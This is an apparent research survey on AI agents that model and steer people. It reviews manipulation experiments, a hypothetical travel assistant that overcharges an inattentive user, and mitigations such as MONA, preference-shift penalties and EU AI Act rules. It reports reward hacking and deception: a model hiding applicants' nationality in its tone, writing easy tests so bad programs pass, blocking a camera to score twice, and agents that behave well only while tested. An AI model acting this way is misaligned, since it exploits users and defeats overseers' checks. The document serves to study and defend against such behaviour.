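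Robots can also steer people in order to predict them better. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both begin by mixing batter, so a robot learns little about a person's goal by watching this step. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that looks for moments when people with different goals would act differently, and tries to make them happen sooner. Suppose pancakes and muffins are equally likely, and that once the batter is ready, 90% of pancake makers and 10% of muffin makers would reach for a frying pan. Seeing the person reach for the pan then raises the probability of pancakes from 50% to 90%.

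The robot weighs this information against progress on the task. It inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than it did with other methods, both when it helped with cooking and when it searched for a person in hide-and-seek. In hide-and-seek, better predictions helped the robot against the person. The method assumes the robot already has a list of possible goals and realistic ways of pursuing each, and that the person doesn't change goals during the task.

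An assistant could test Dana in a similar way by offering her a slightly overpriced room early on. It would learn whether she checks, which would be useful for every later trip.

### Changing what people choose

Most trials of language models on real people do not involve simulated humans. Researchers usually instruct a model to steer people, which can show how susceptible people are but not what a model would learn to do by itself. The trials also differ in whether they measure what people believe, what they choose, or how much they rely on the agent afterwards, and a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others.

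In one financial experiment, 3,700 participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome, so it was the better choice whatever a person's attitude to risk. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that a chatbot instructed to promote the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

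In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 233 people on decisions about invented purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of GPT-4o tried to help. Another had a hidden goal. Its instructions gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics.

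| Change in people's preference | Helpful | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: toward a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: toward the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: toward a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: toward the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures for harmful changes in purchases (35.8% with the helpful version and 62.3% with the hidden-goal version), but the gap between the two versions is large either way. The rate is well above zero even with the helpful version, partly because switching from one harmful option to another also counts as a harmful change.

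The list of tactics made GPT-4o almost no better at steering people. It could already do so when its instructions gave it an incentive, so training that rewards a harmful result might not have to teach a model much about manipulation. But the points in this experiment were only described in GPT-4o's instructions, not used to train it. The participants were also rating imaginary products for an imaginary buyer, and someone spending their own $190 might be harder to persuade.

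The experiment provides little evidence about who is easiest to steer. All three versions of GPT-4o received each person's personality scores, so nobody can tell whether the scores helped. The researchers also tested whether 27 factors, including age, personality and trust in AI, were related to how people's preferences changed. In each of the two kinds of problem, only one factor was significantly related, which is about what chance alone would produce.

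*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of trials, in which money was at stake or appeared to be. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People talked with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The model had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In some conversations it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, and in the others it was instructed not to deceive people or invent facts. A comparison group read cards that favored one side.

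Afterwards, the researchers asked people for their views and offered them the chance to act. Depending on the topic, people could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up or invest part of a bonus. The charities and products were made up, but people only learned this at the end. The table shows where talking with the model had more effect than reading the cards.

| Topic | Changed people's minds | Led to a petition signature or request for advice | Led people to commit money |
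|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | No clear difference |
| Investment | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| Food supplements | Only with manipulative tactics | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The model could change people's minds on all three topics, but it led them to commit more money only in the investment task. The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows only what conversation added to an ordinary sales pitch, and the total influence may have been larger. The two investments differed in risk and neither was plainly worse, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake.

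In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions were about equally effective. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged an outside group. These are only correlations, and the model may have started appealing to fear and guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

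Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants. The model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with people, probably because simulated participants converse differently. A developer who tested only in simulation would have overestimated how often the model manipulated people in this case. Results from one group of people also didn't reliably hold for another. People in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a simulated human built from American recordings may be a poor model of an Indian customer.

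### Changing what people believe

Researchers have studied political opinions more than any other outcome. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities ran three experiments with more than 76,000 people, in which 19 language models argued for positions on over 700 issues. AISI's *How do AI models persuade* reports that training a model on examples of persuasive conversations increased its influence more than making it larger did. A small open model trained this way became at least as persuasive as much larger ones.

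This is the closest of the political experiments to an agent that learns to influence people, though the training used examples of persuasive conversations and did not depend on a simulated listener. The training also made the models less accurate. Telling models to use lots of facts had the same two effects, making them 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade did, but less accurate. AISI suggests that a model may run out of reliable claims as it makes more of them. The false claims may not be what persuades people. El and Zou found a similar trade-off in most of their tests with simulated audiences.

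Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. This is reassuring about political messages aimed at particular personalities, but it has little bearing on Dana's case, because the assistant only needs to predict that she won't check.

Newer models are also persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven recent models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

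In all of these political experiments, researchers asked people to discuss the issue or look at a message about it. An agent would have to be subtler to avoid suspicion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler approach with 3,160 people who used a chatbot in their everyday lives. For the first four weeks, the chatbot behaved normally so that people could get used to it and come to trust it. For the next eight weeks, some people used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject could come up naturally, such as in a conversation about the economy.

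The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move a person with the median opinion past about 1.4% of other people. At the end of the experiment, some people who had used the normal chatbot had one conversation in which it argued openly about basic income. This shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move that person past about 14% of other people.

The researchers chose a topic on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, so the small covert effect is good evidence that hints dropped into everyday conversations are a weak way to change political views. They conclude that a company would have to argue openly to have much influence, which would make it easier to regulate and more likely to annoy its customers. But the covert chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment, so someone who never discussed the economy may have heard little of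 its case. It was also following instructions, and the experiment did not test a chatbot that learned from each user's reactions, which might find better moments or better arguments.

### Changing how much people rely

The weak effect on political views may not carry over to other kinds of covert steering. To change someone's opinion of basic income, a chatbot has to give them reasons, which are hard to hide. An assistant that books an expensive room changes the result without changing the customer's opinions, as long as the customer keeps relying on it.

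Few of the experiments measured reliance directly. In Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game, people sent more money as the fair trustee's repayments earned their trust, and the profit-seeking trustee used the same response to increase its earnings. In the 225-person decision-aid experiment, well-timed mistakes made people follow an AI's advice less often. These results suggest that programs can both raise and lower reliance, but habits like Dana's form over months, while the trust game lasted only ten rounds and the decision-aid experiment only 26 photographs.

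The political chatbot talked with people for months, and the researchers deliberately let it build trust before it began to argue. They were interested in its effect on people's opinions, which is a separate matter from whether people also stopped checking its answers to other questions. Whether people stop checking is more relevant to an agent that handles their work or money.

People's impressions of an agent give some idea of whether they would keep using it. In Sabour and colleagues' purchase task, 87% of people called the version with a hidden goal helpful, and 98% said the same of the version that tried to help. Only 13% mentioned signs of the hidden-goal version's ulterior motive, although the researchers hadn't asked about this directly. When that version also had a list of tactics, 29% mentioned such signs, though it steered people no better. An agent that learned from its users'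 reactions would therefore have a reason to avoid obvious tactics.

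## How can an agent use a model of its partner without exploiting them?

The travel assistant profits from Dana's habit of not checking because it can predict her, chooses what to offer her and earns more when she overpays. Its developer could change what it earns, remove the benefit of influencing her or limit what it knows about her. Other people could make it easier for her to check, test the assistant before its release or prohibit some of what it does. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some interfere with others.

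### Giving the agent a share in its partner's payoff

In the ten-round trust game with the forgetful investor, the selfish trustee did best by sharing the pot in one round and keeping it in the next. Suppose the developer adds the investor's earnings to the trustee's reward, multiplied by a weight *w*:

reward = trustee's earnings + w × investor's earnings

Each time the trustee keeps a full pot before the last round, it gains 6 units over two rounds, while the investor loses 38: 30 in the first of these rounds and 8 in the second. With the new reward, the trustee cheats like this only if 6 is more than 38*w*, which means *w* is below about 0.16. In the last round, cheating just moves 30 units from the investor to the trustee, so it raises the trustee's reward whenever *w* is below 1.

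| Weight w | Trustee's best policy | Trustee earns | Investor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | Keep the pot in every second round | 342 | 114 |
| 0.16 to 1 | Keep the pot only in the last round | 318 | 266 |
| Above 1 | Always return half | 288 | 296 |

A small weight on the investor's money achieves most of the possible improvement because repeated cheating costs the investor far more than it brings the trustee. To protect the investor's last 30 units, the trustee would have to value the investor's money above its own, and few companies would build such an agent. The travel assistant also needs only a modest weight. The $190 room earns it $10 more in commission but costs Dana $40 more, so it will offer her the cheaper room if it values each dollar she saves at more than 25 cents of its own commission.

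Measuring what the partner gets is difficult. Suppose *w* is 1, but the developer's records capture only a tenth of the investor's losses. An unfair return that costs the investor 38 units then lowers the reward by only 3.8, less than the 6 units gained, so the trustee goes back to alternating. Dana's loss is especially easy to miss because her bill doesn't show the price of the room that the assistant left out.

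Customer ratings are easier to collect, but Dana would rate a pleasant $190 room as highly as a pleasant $150 one. Ratings can also teach an agent to mislead people. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do this to win approval, and neither safety data nor a judge reliably prevented it. A bonus for correct advice, like Guo and colleagues' trust-seeking reward, doesn't require ratings, but someone has to know which advice was correct.

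### Penalizing changes in people

A developer who can't measure what is good for someone may still be able to estimate how much an agent changes them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed. A recommender that maximizes long-term engagement can increase it by shifting people's tastes toward those that are easiest to satisfy.

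The researchers trained a human model on records of what users had seen and chosen, so that it could estimate a user's current tastes and predict how a new recommender would change them. They then gave the items a user picked three scores, based on the user's current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The recommender's reward was the sum of these scores. A recommender that turned a gardening enthusiast into a gambling enthusiast would score well on current tastes but badly on the other two.

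The table shows results with simulated users. The shortsighted recommender considers only the next choice, and the farsighted ones plan for the whole interaction.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortsighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Farsighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Farsighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

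Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which would matter to a company that sells advertising. The higher sum is less impressive than it looks because the penalized recommender learned to maximize it.

These recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users whose tastes the researchers wanted to protect. A company would have to use its human model instead, and the researchers tested this too. A penalized recommender trained only on the human model scored 15.52 with the simulated users, almost as high as before. But the human model overrated the unpenalized recommender trained on it, giving it 7.17 when it scored only 3.36 with the simulated users. A developer who trusted the human model would have picked the right recommender but underestimated the damage the other would do.

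Whether a change counts as harmful depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a person's original tastes, the penalty discourages showing them anything that might give them a new interest. The other baseline, a random feed, is meant to approximate how tastes would develop without a recommender, but nobody develops their tastes from a random feed. The researchers combined the two baselines because they didn't fully trust either, and they accept that their method will penalize some harmless recommenders.

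An assistant that affects people's vigilance raises the same problem. Suppose Dana opened every itinerary in her first month. Using that month as the baseline would penalize the assistant for earning her trust through good service. A better baseline is how often she would check after the same number of trips with an honest assistant, but estimating this requires a good human model. Even a perfect penalty on changes in her behavior would not stop an assistant from exploiting a habit she already had.

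### Removing the reward for influence

A developer can also arrange for the agent to earn nothing by influencing someone. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by marking some parts of the world as delicate, meaning that they are easy to manipulate and that it is hard to say what state they should be in. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent then chooses actions by a modified score:

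score of an action = expected reward if the agent takes it, but the delicate part develops as it would have after a default action

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns it 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to earn 10 points. If the person's position is delicate, the agent calculates its score as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

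That last detail limits how well the method could protect Dana. If her vigilance is delicate, the assistant has no incentive to encourage her to rely on it and check less. But if she has already stopped checking because she is busy, the assistant can still exploit her reliance by offering her the $190 room, just as the other agent walks past a person who is already in the river.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated recommenders whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Treating tastes as delicate slowed the drift in tastes without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, since even random recommendations changed these users. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part can withstand unintended influence, and the researchers know of no way to prove that it can. They also note that estimating the modified score over several steps requires a simulation or strong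 assumptions, because experiments alone can't separate the paths. If the simulation includes people, its errors carry over into the score.

Another way to limit influence is to shorten the agent's planning horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, train an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, which is like setting the discount factor γ to zero. To keep it capable of longer tasks, an overseer adds a reward for steps that look useful for what comes later:

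reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer can be a person or a program, but must judge each step before seeing its outcome. The agent can therefore learn a long plan only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, decided whether to approve invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A second language model penalized it for mentioning nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

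With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, then used the difference in tone to decide. Its decisions became much less accurate when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, which shows that it was relying on nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

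In another experiment, the same kind of model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were so easy that bad programs passed. The MONA version earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by tests the researchers had kept aside. In the third experiment, a simple grid game, an agent could block a camera and then score twice. The farther ahead the agent planned, the more likely it was to find this trick.

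The protection works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten applications, the hidden signals returned. This creates a dilemma for developers who want to stop chatbots from lying about bookings. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that raters see a simulation of what happens after a reply before they rate it, which would show them that nobody had reserved the table. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback can reward long deceptive plans, and prefer to catch single bad replies in other ways.

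MONA can't prevent an agent from doing harm in a single step, such as flattering a user or offering Dana the $190 room. The agent still has a reason to impress the overseer. And because it can learn only plans the overseer understands, it will miss some excellent ones. For these reasons, the researchers didn't recommend the method in January 2025 for the systems of the time, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. Agents have become much more capable since then.

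Removing the reward for influence can also remove a reason to be honest. If the developer makes the selfish trustee ignore how its returns affect later rounds and changes nothing else, the trustee never returns anything. The investor then earns 152 units, compared with 266 with a trustee that cheats only at the end. A shortsighted trustee shares the pot only if the weight on the investor's earnings is above 1, instead of above 0.16. In MONA, the overseer's approval could replace the lost reason to be honest, but for a full pot it would have to be worth more than the 30 units the trustee gives up.

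### Building agents that know less about people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that some advanced AI systems should not model people at all. It imagines asking a very capable system to design a city's transit network, which experts then examine and approve. If the system knows nothing about people, it could not have tailored the design to the experts' blind spots, so their approval is good evidence that the design works. But a system that can predict what experts like may have produced a design that only looks good. The paper compares this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, whose score is then weaker evidence of how well they know the subject.

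They also argue that only a small change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them. A programming error in a system without a model of human psychology might produce a useless design, but the same error in a system with such a model could produce a persuasive and harmful one.

Kumar and Garrabrant raise the main objections themselves. Helping people usually requires predicting what they want, and it is hard to describe a useful task so fully that a system can do it without these predictions. Even a problem that seems unrelated to people contains clues about whoever wrote it. Human oversight adds to the difficulty, because an agent that learns from people's corrections also learns about those people.

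The proposal makes most sense for narrow technical work. A travel assistant is not much use if it can't predict whether Dana wants an aisle seat. An assistant built on a language model has also already learned a lot about people from their writing, and developers who train agents with varied simulated partners are teaching them to tell people apart.

A more practical version would withhold only the information that makes exploitation profitable. Dana's assistant needs to know her preferences, but not how often she opens her itineraries. Withholding this protects her only while most customers check their itineraries, because otherwise the assistant earns more by offering everyone the $190 room.

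It is also hard to hide one fact about a person from an agent while revealing others. Williams and colleagues' chatbot could often identify susceptible users by how they talked, even without notes about them. Dana's assistant might infer her habit from how quickly she approves a booking. A developer can test for this by training a separate program to predict the hidden fact from everything the agent sees. If the program succeeds, the agent could probably infer the fact too.

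### Making it cheaper to check

Making the assistant's choices easier to check can also change how Dana behaves. In the earlier quantal response example, she checked only 12% of the time because checking cost her $3 and saved her $1 on average. If the booking page showed the cheapest comparable room next to the assistant's choice, checking might cost her only 50 cents of her time, and the same formula predicts that she would check 62% of the time.

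*Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models how the cost of checking affects both users and developers. It defines trust as checking less often, which makes trust a form of reliance. In its main example, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. The user gains 4 points per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 points in each round that the user adopts the system, but spends 0.5 of this if the system is safe and loses 0.1 as a penalty if it is unsafe. Some users always adopt the system without checking, some never adopt it, and some check every round and leave if they find it unsafe. Others check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time.

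| | Safe developer earns per round | Unsafe developer earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| User never checks | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| User checks | 3.5 | 0.39 |

With these numbers, a developer does better to make its system safe as long as about 11% of its users check it and none refuse to adopt it. The other users benefit from this checking, but each user would rather leave it to someone else, and once too few check, the developer does better with an unsafe system. Users who check less after a good record reduce this problem because they spend less than half as much on checking as those who always check, yet still punish an unsafe developer.

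Bashir and colleagues found three stable long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe systems, adopt unsafe systems, or adopt safe ones. People keep using unsafe systems if they are still better than nothing and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. Dana is in this position, since even an assistant that overcharges her saves her an hour of work. Adoption of safe systems without checking is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

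The researchers also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned by Q-learning. The penalty was again too small to deter unsafe development by itself. When users lost 1 point per round for checking, enough of them still checked to keep developers from turning unsafe. At 1.5 points, more developers became unsafe. At 2 points, users stopped checking, developers stopped making safe systems, and users gave up on the technology. When users and developers tried a random strategy 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were still safe at 2 points. Occasional random checks can therefore protect people, much as they would protect Dana.

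The model contains no real people. In it, a check always reveals whether a system is safe, and developers offer everyone the same system. The last assumption matters most for agents that model people. If an agent can tell who checks, it can treat Omar well and overcharge Dana, and his checking no longer protects her. To protect others, the 11% who check would have to do so in ways the agent can't predict, or check other people's transactions as well as their own. An independent auditor who examines a random sample of all bookings could do both.

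Making checking easier also helps only if the information people check against comes from a source the agent doesn't control. Li and Yin's altered explanations changed people's decisions without seeming less useful. If the assistant chooses which "comparable" room to display, it can pick an even more expensive one.

### A test for exploitation

A developer who has taken all these precautions still needs to check whether the finished agent exploits anyone. The following test, which is a new proposal and not an established method, compares people's payoffs when the agent uses its human model with their payoffs when it doesn't.

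The developer trains the agent as usual, then trains two comparison agents with the same reward and available actions. The first can't see any partner's history, so it can't treat partners differently because of their habits. Comparing the original agent with this one shows whether the original takes advantage of differences between people. The second practices with partners who replay moves recorded in other games, so it can't learn how people react to what it does. Comparing the original with the second shows whether the original takes advantage of reactions that most people share.

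The simulated partners in the test should make different kinds of mistakes. Some reason only one or two steps ahead, some choose with varying amounts of randomness, and some learn from experience with short or long memories. The developer trains the agent without one of these groups, tests it on all of them, and repeats with a different group left out. An agent that harms only the kinds of partners it trained with may have learned quirks of the simulation, but if it also harms the kind left out, the behavior is more likely to carry over to people.

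For each type of partner, the developer records two changes relative to a comparison agent. The agent exploits that type if its own earnings rise and the partner's fall. Here is how the earlier examples would come out, using the agent without histories for the travel assistant and the agent that practiced on replayed moves for the trustee:

| Example | Change in agent's earnings | Change in partner's position | Exploits the partner? |
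|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and Dana, 30% of customers never look | +$10 | −$40 | Yes |
| Assistant and Omar, 30% never look | None | None | No |
| Assistant and Dana, 70% never look | None | None | No |
| Trustee that keeps every second pot | +198 units | −38 units | Yes |
| Trustee that cheats only in the last round | +174 units | +114 units | No |

Developers must separate the results by type of partner, because an average can hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. They can easily simulate thousands of partners of each rare type.

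The test would miss several kinds of harm. It finds no exploitation when 70% of customers never look, even though Dana still overpays, so the developer would also need to compare the agent with an assistant rewarded for saving customers money. The test also can't detect harm that the payoffs leave out, such as a false belief or a lost skill. Partners who follow a fixed rule can't show whether an agent builds trust in order to betray it, so the result for slow betrayals depends entirely on how realistic the learning partners are.

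The simulated partners don't get tired, form habits or talk to each other, as real people do. A follow-up trial with volunteers and small stakes, like the games that Dezfouli and colleagues used, could show whether the simulated results hold for people. An agent might also behave well only while someone is testing it. The developer could make tests harder for the agent to recognize by mixing test partners with ordinary ones.

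### Do the rules reach steering that nobody intended?

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems. In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the Commission sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

- A company sells the system, puts it into service or uses it.
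- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the prohibition covers systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it, despite the word "purposefully". One of the examples is a system that learns to manipulate during reinforcement learning because people then rate it more highly. The guidelines also apply the prohibition to deception that a system learns because it improves performance. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

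The guidelines exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. It is unclear how a court would apply this to a habit that an agent learned from its reward. A company could call the habit a side effect of training for customer satisfaction. A regulator could answer that the habit isn't incidental, because the agent behaves this way when the reward favors it. The comparison in the proposed test would help by showing whether the agent benefits from the behavior. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecommunications and energy regulator, also notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding.

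The requirement of significant harm excludes more cases than the question of intent does. A chatbot that persuades a transplant patient to skip medication could well meet it. An assistant that costs Dana $40 on a trip probably doesn't, even if it does the same to a million other customers. The assistant might not meet the second condition either, since it tells her nothing false. Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but being too busy to read an itinerary is none of these.

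EU consumer law may cover more of these cases, and the AI Act leaves it in force. The European Commission says that a commercial practice can be unfair if it is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. But because this standard is based on the average consumer, it is hard to apply to an agent that singles out unusual consumers.

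The Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A company can therefore train an agent to exploit simulated people without breaking the prohibition. The company becomes responsible once it sells or uses the agent, and under the guidelines, it should have built in safeguards by then.

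Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its plan for managing severe risks from its models. The framework lists capability levels at which a model could become dangerous without extra precautions. The addition covers models that "could be misused to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

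That definition describes a person misusing the model. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, likewise places manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. A separate section covers misalignment, where models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, but its capability levels cover stealth, awareness of being tested and AI research. An assistant that learned to overcharge Dana doesn't fit well in either section, because nobody is misusing it and a hotel booking is not a high-stakes situation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, adds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

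Google DeepMind's tests go somewhat further than its definition. They measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well those tactics work, both with and without instructions to manipulate (Google DeepMind, 2026). But even without those instructions, the model in Akbulut and colleagues' trials had a hidden goal of promoting one side, so these tests still start from an intent to change a person's mind.
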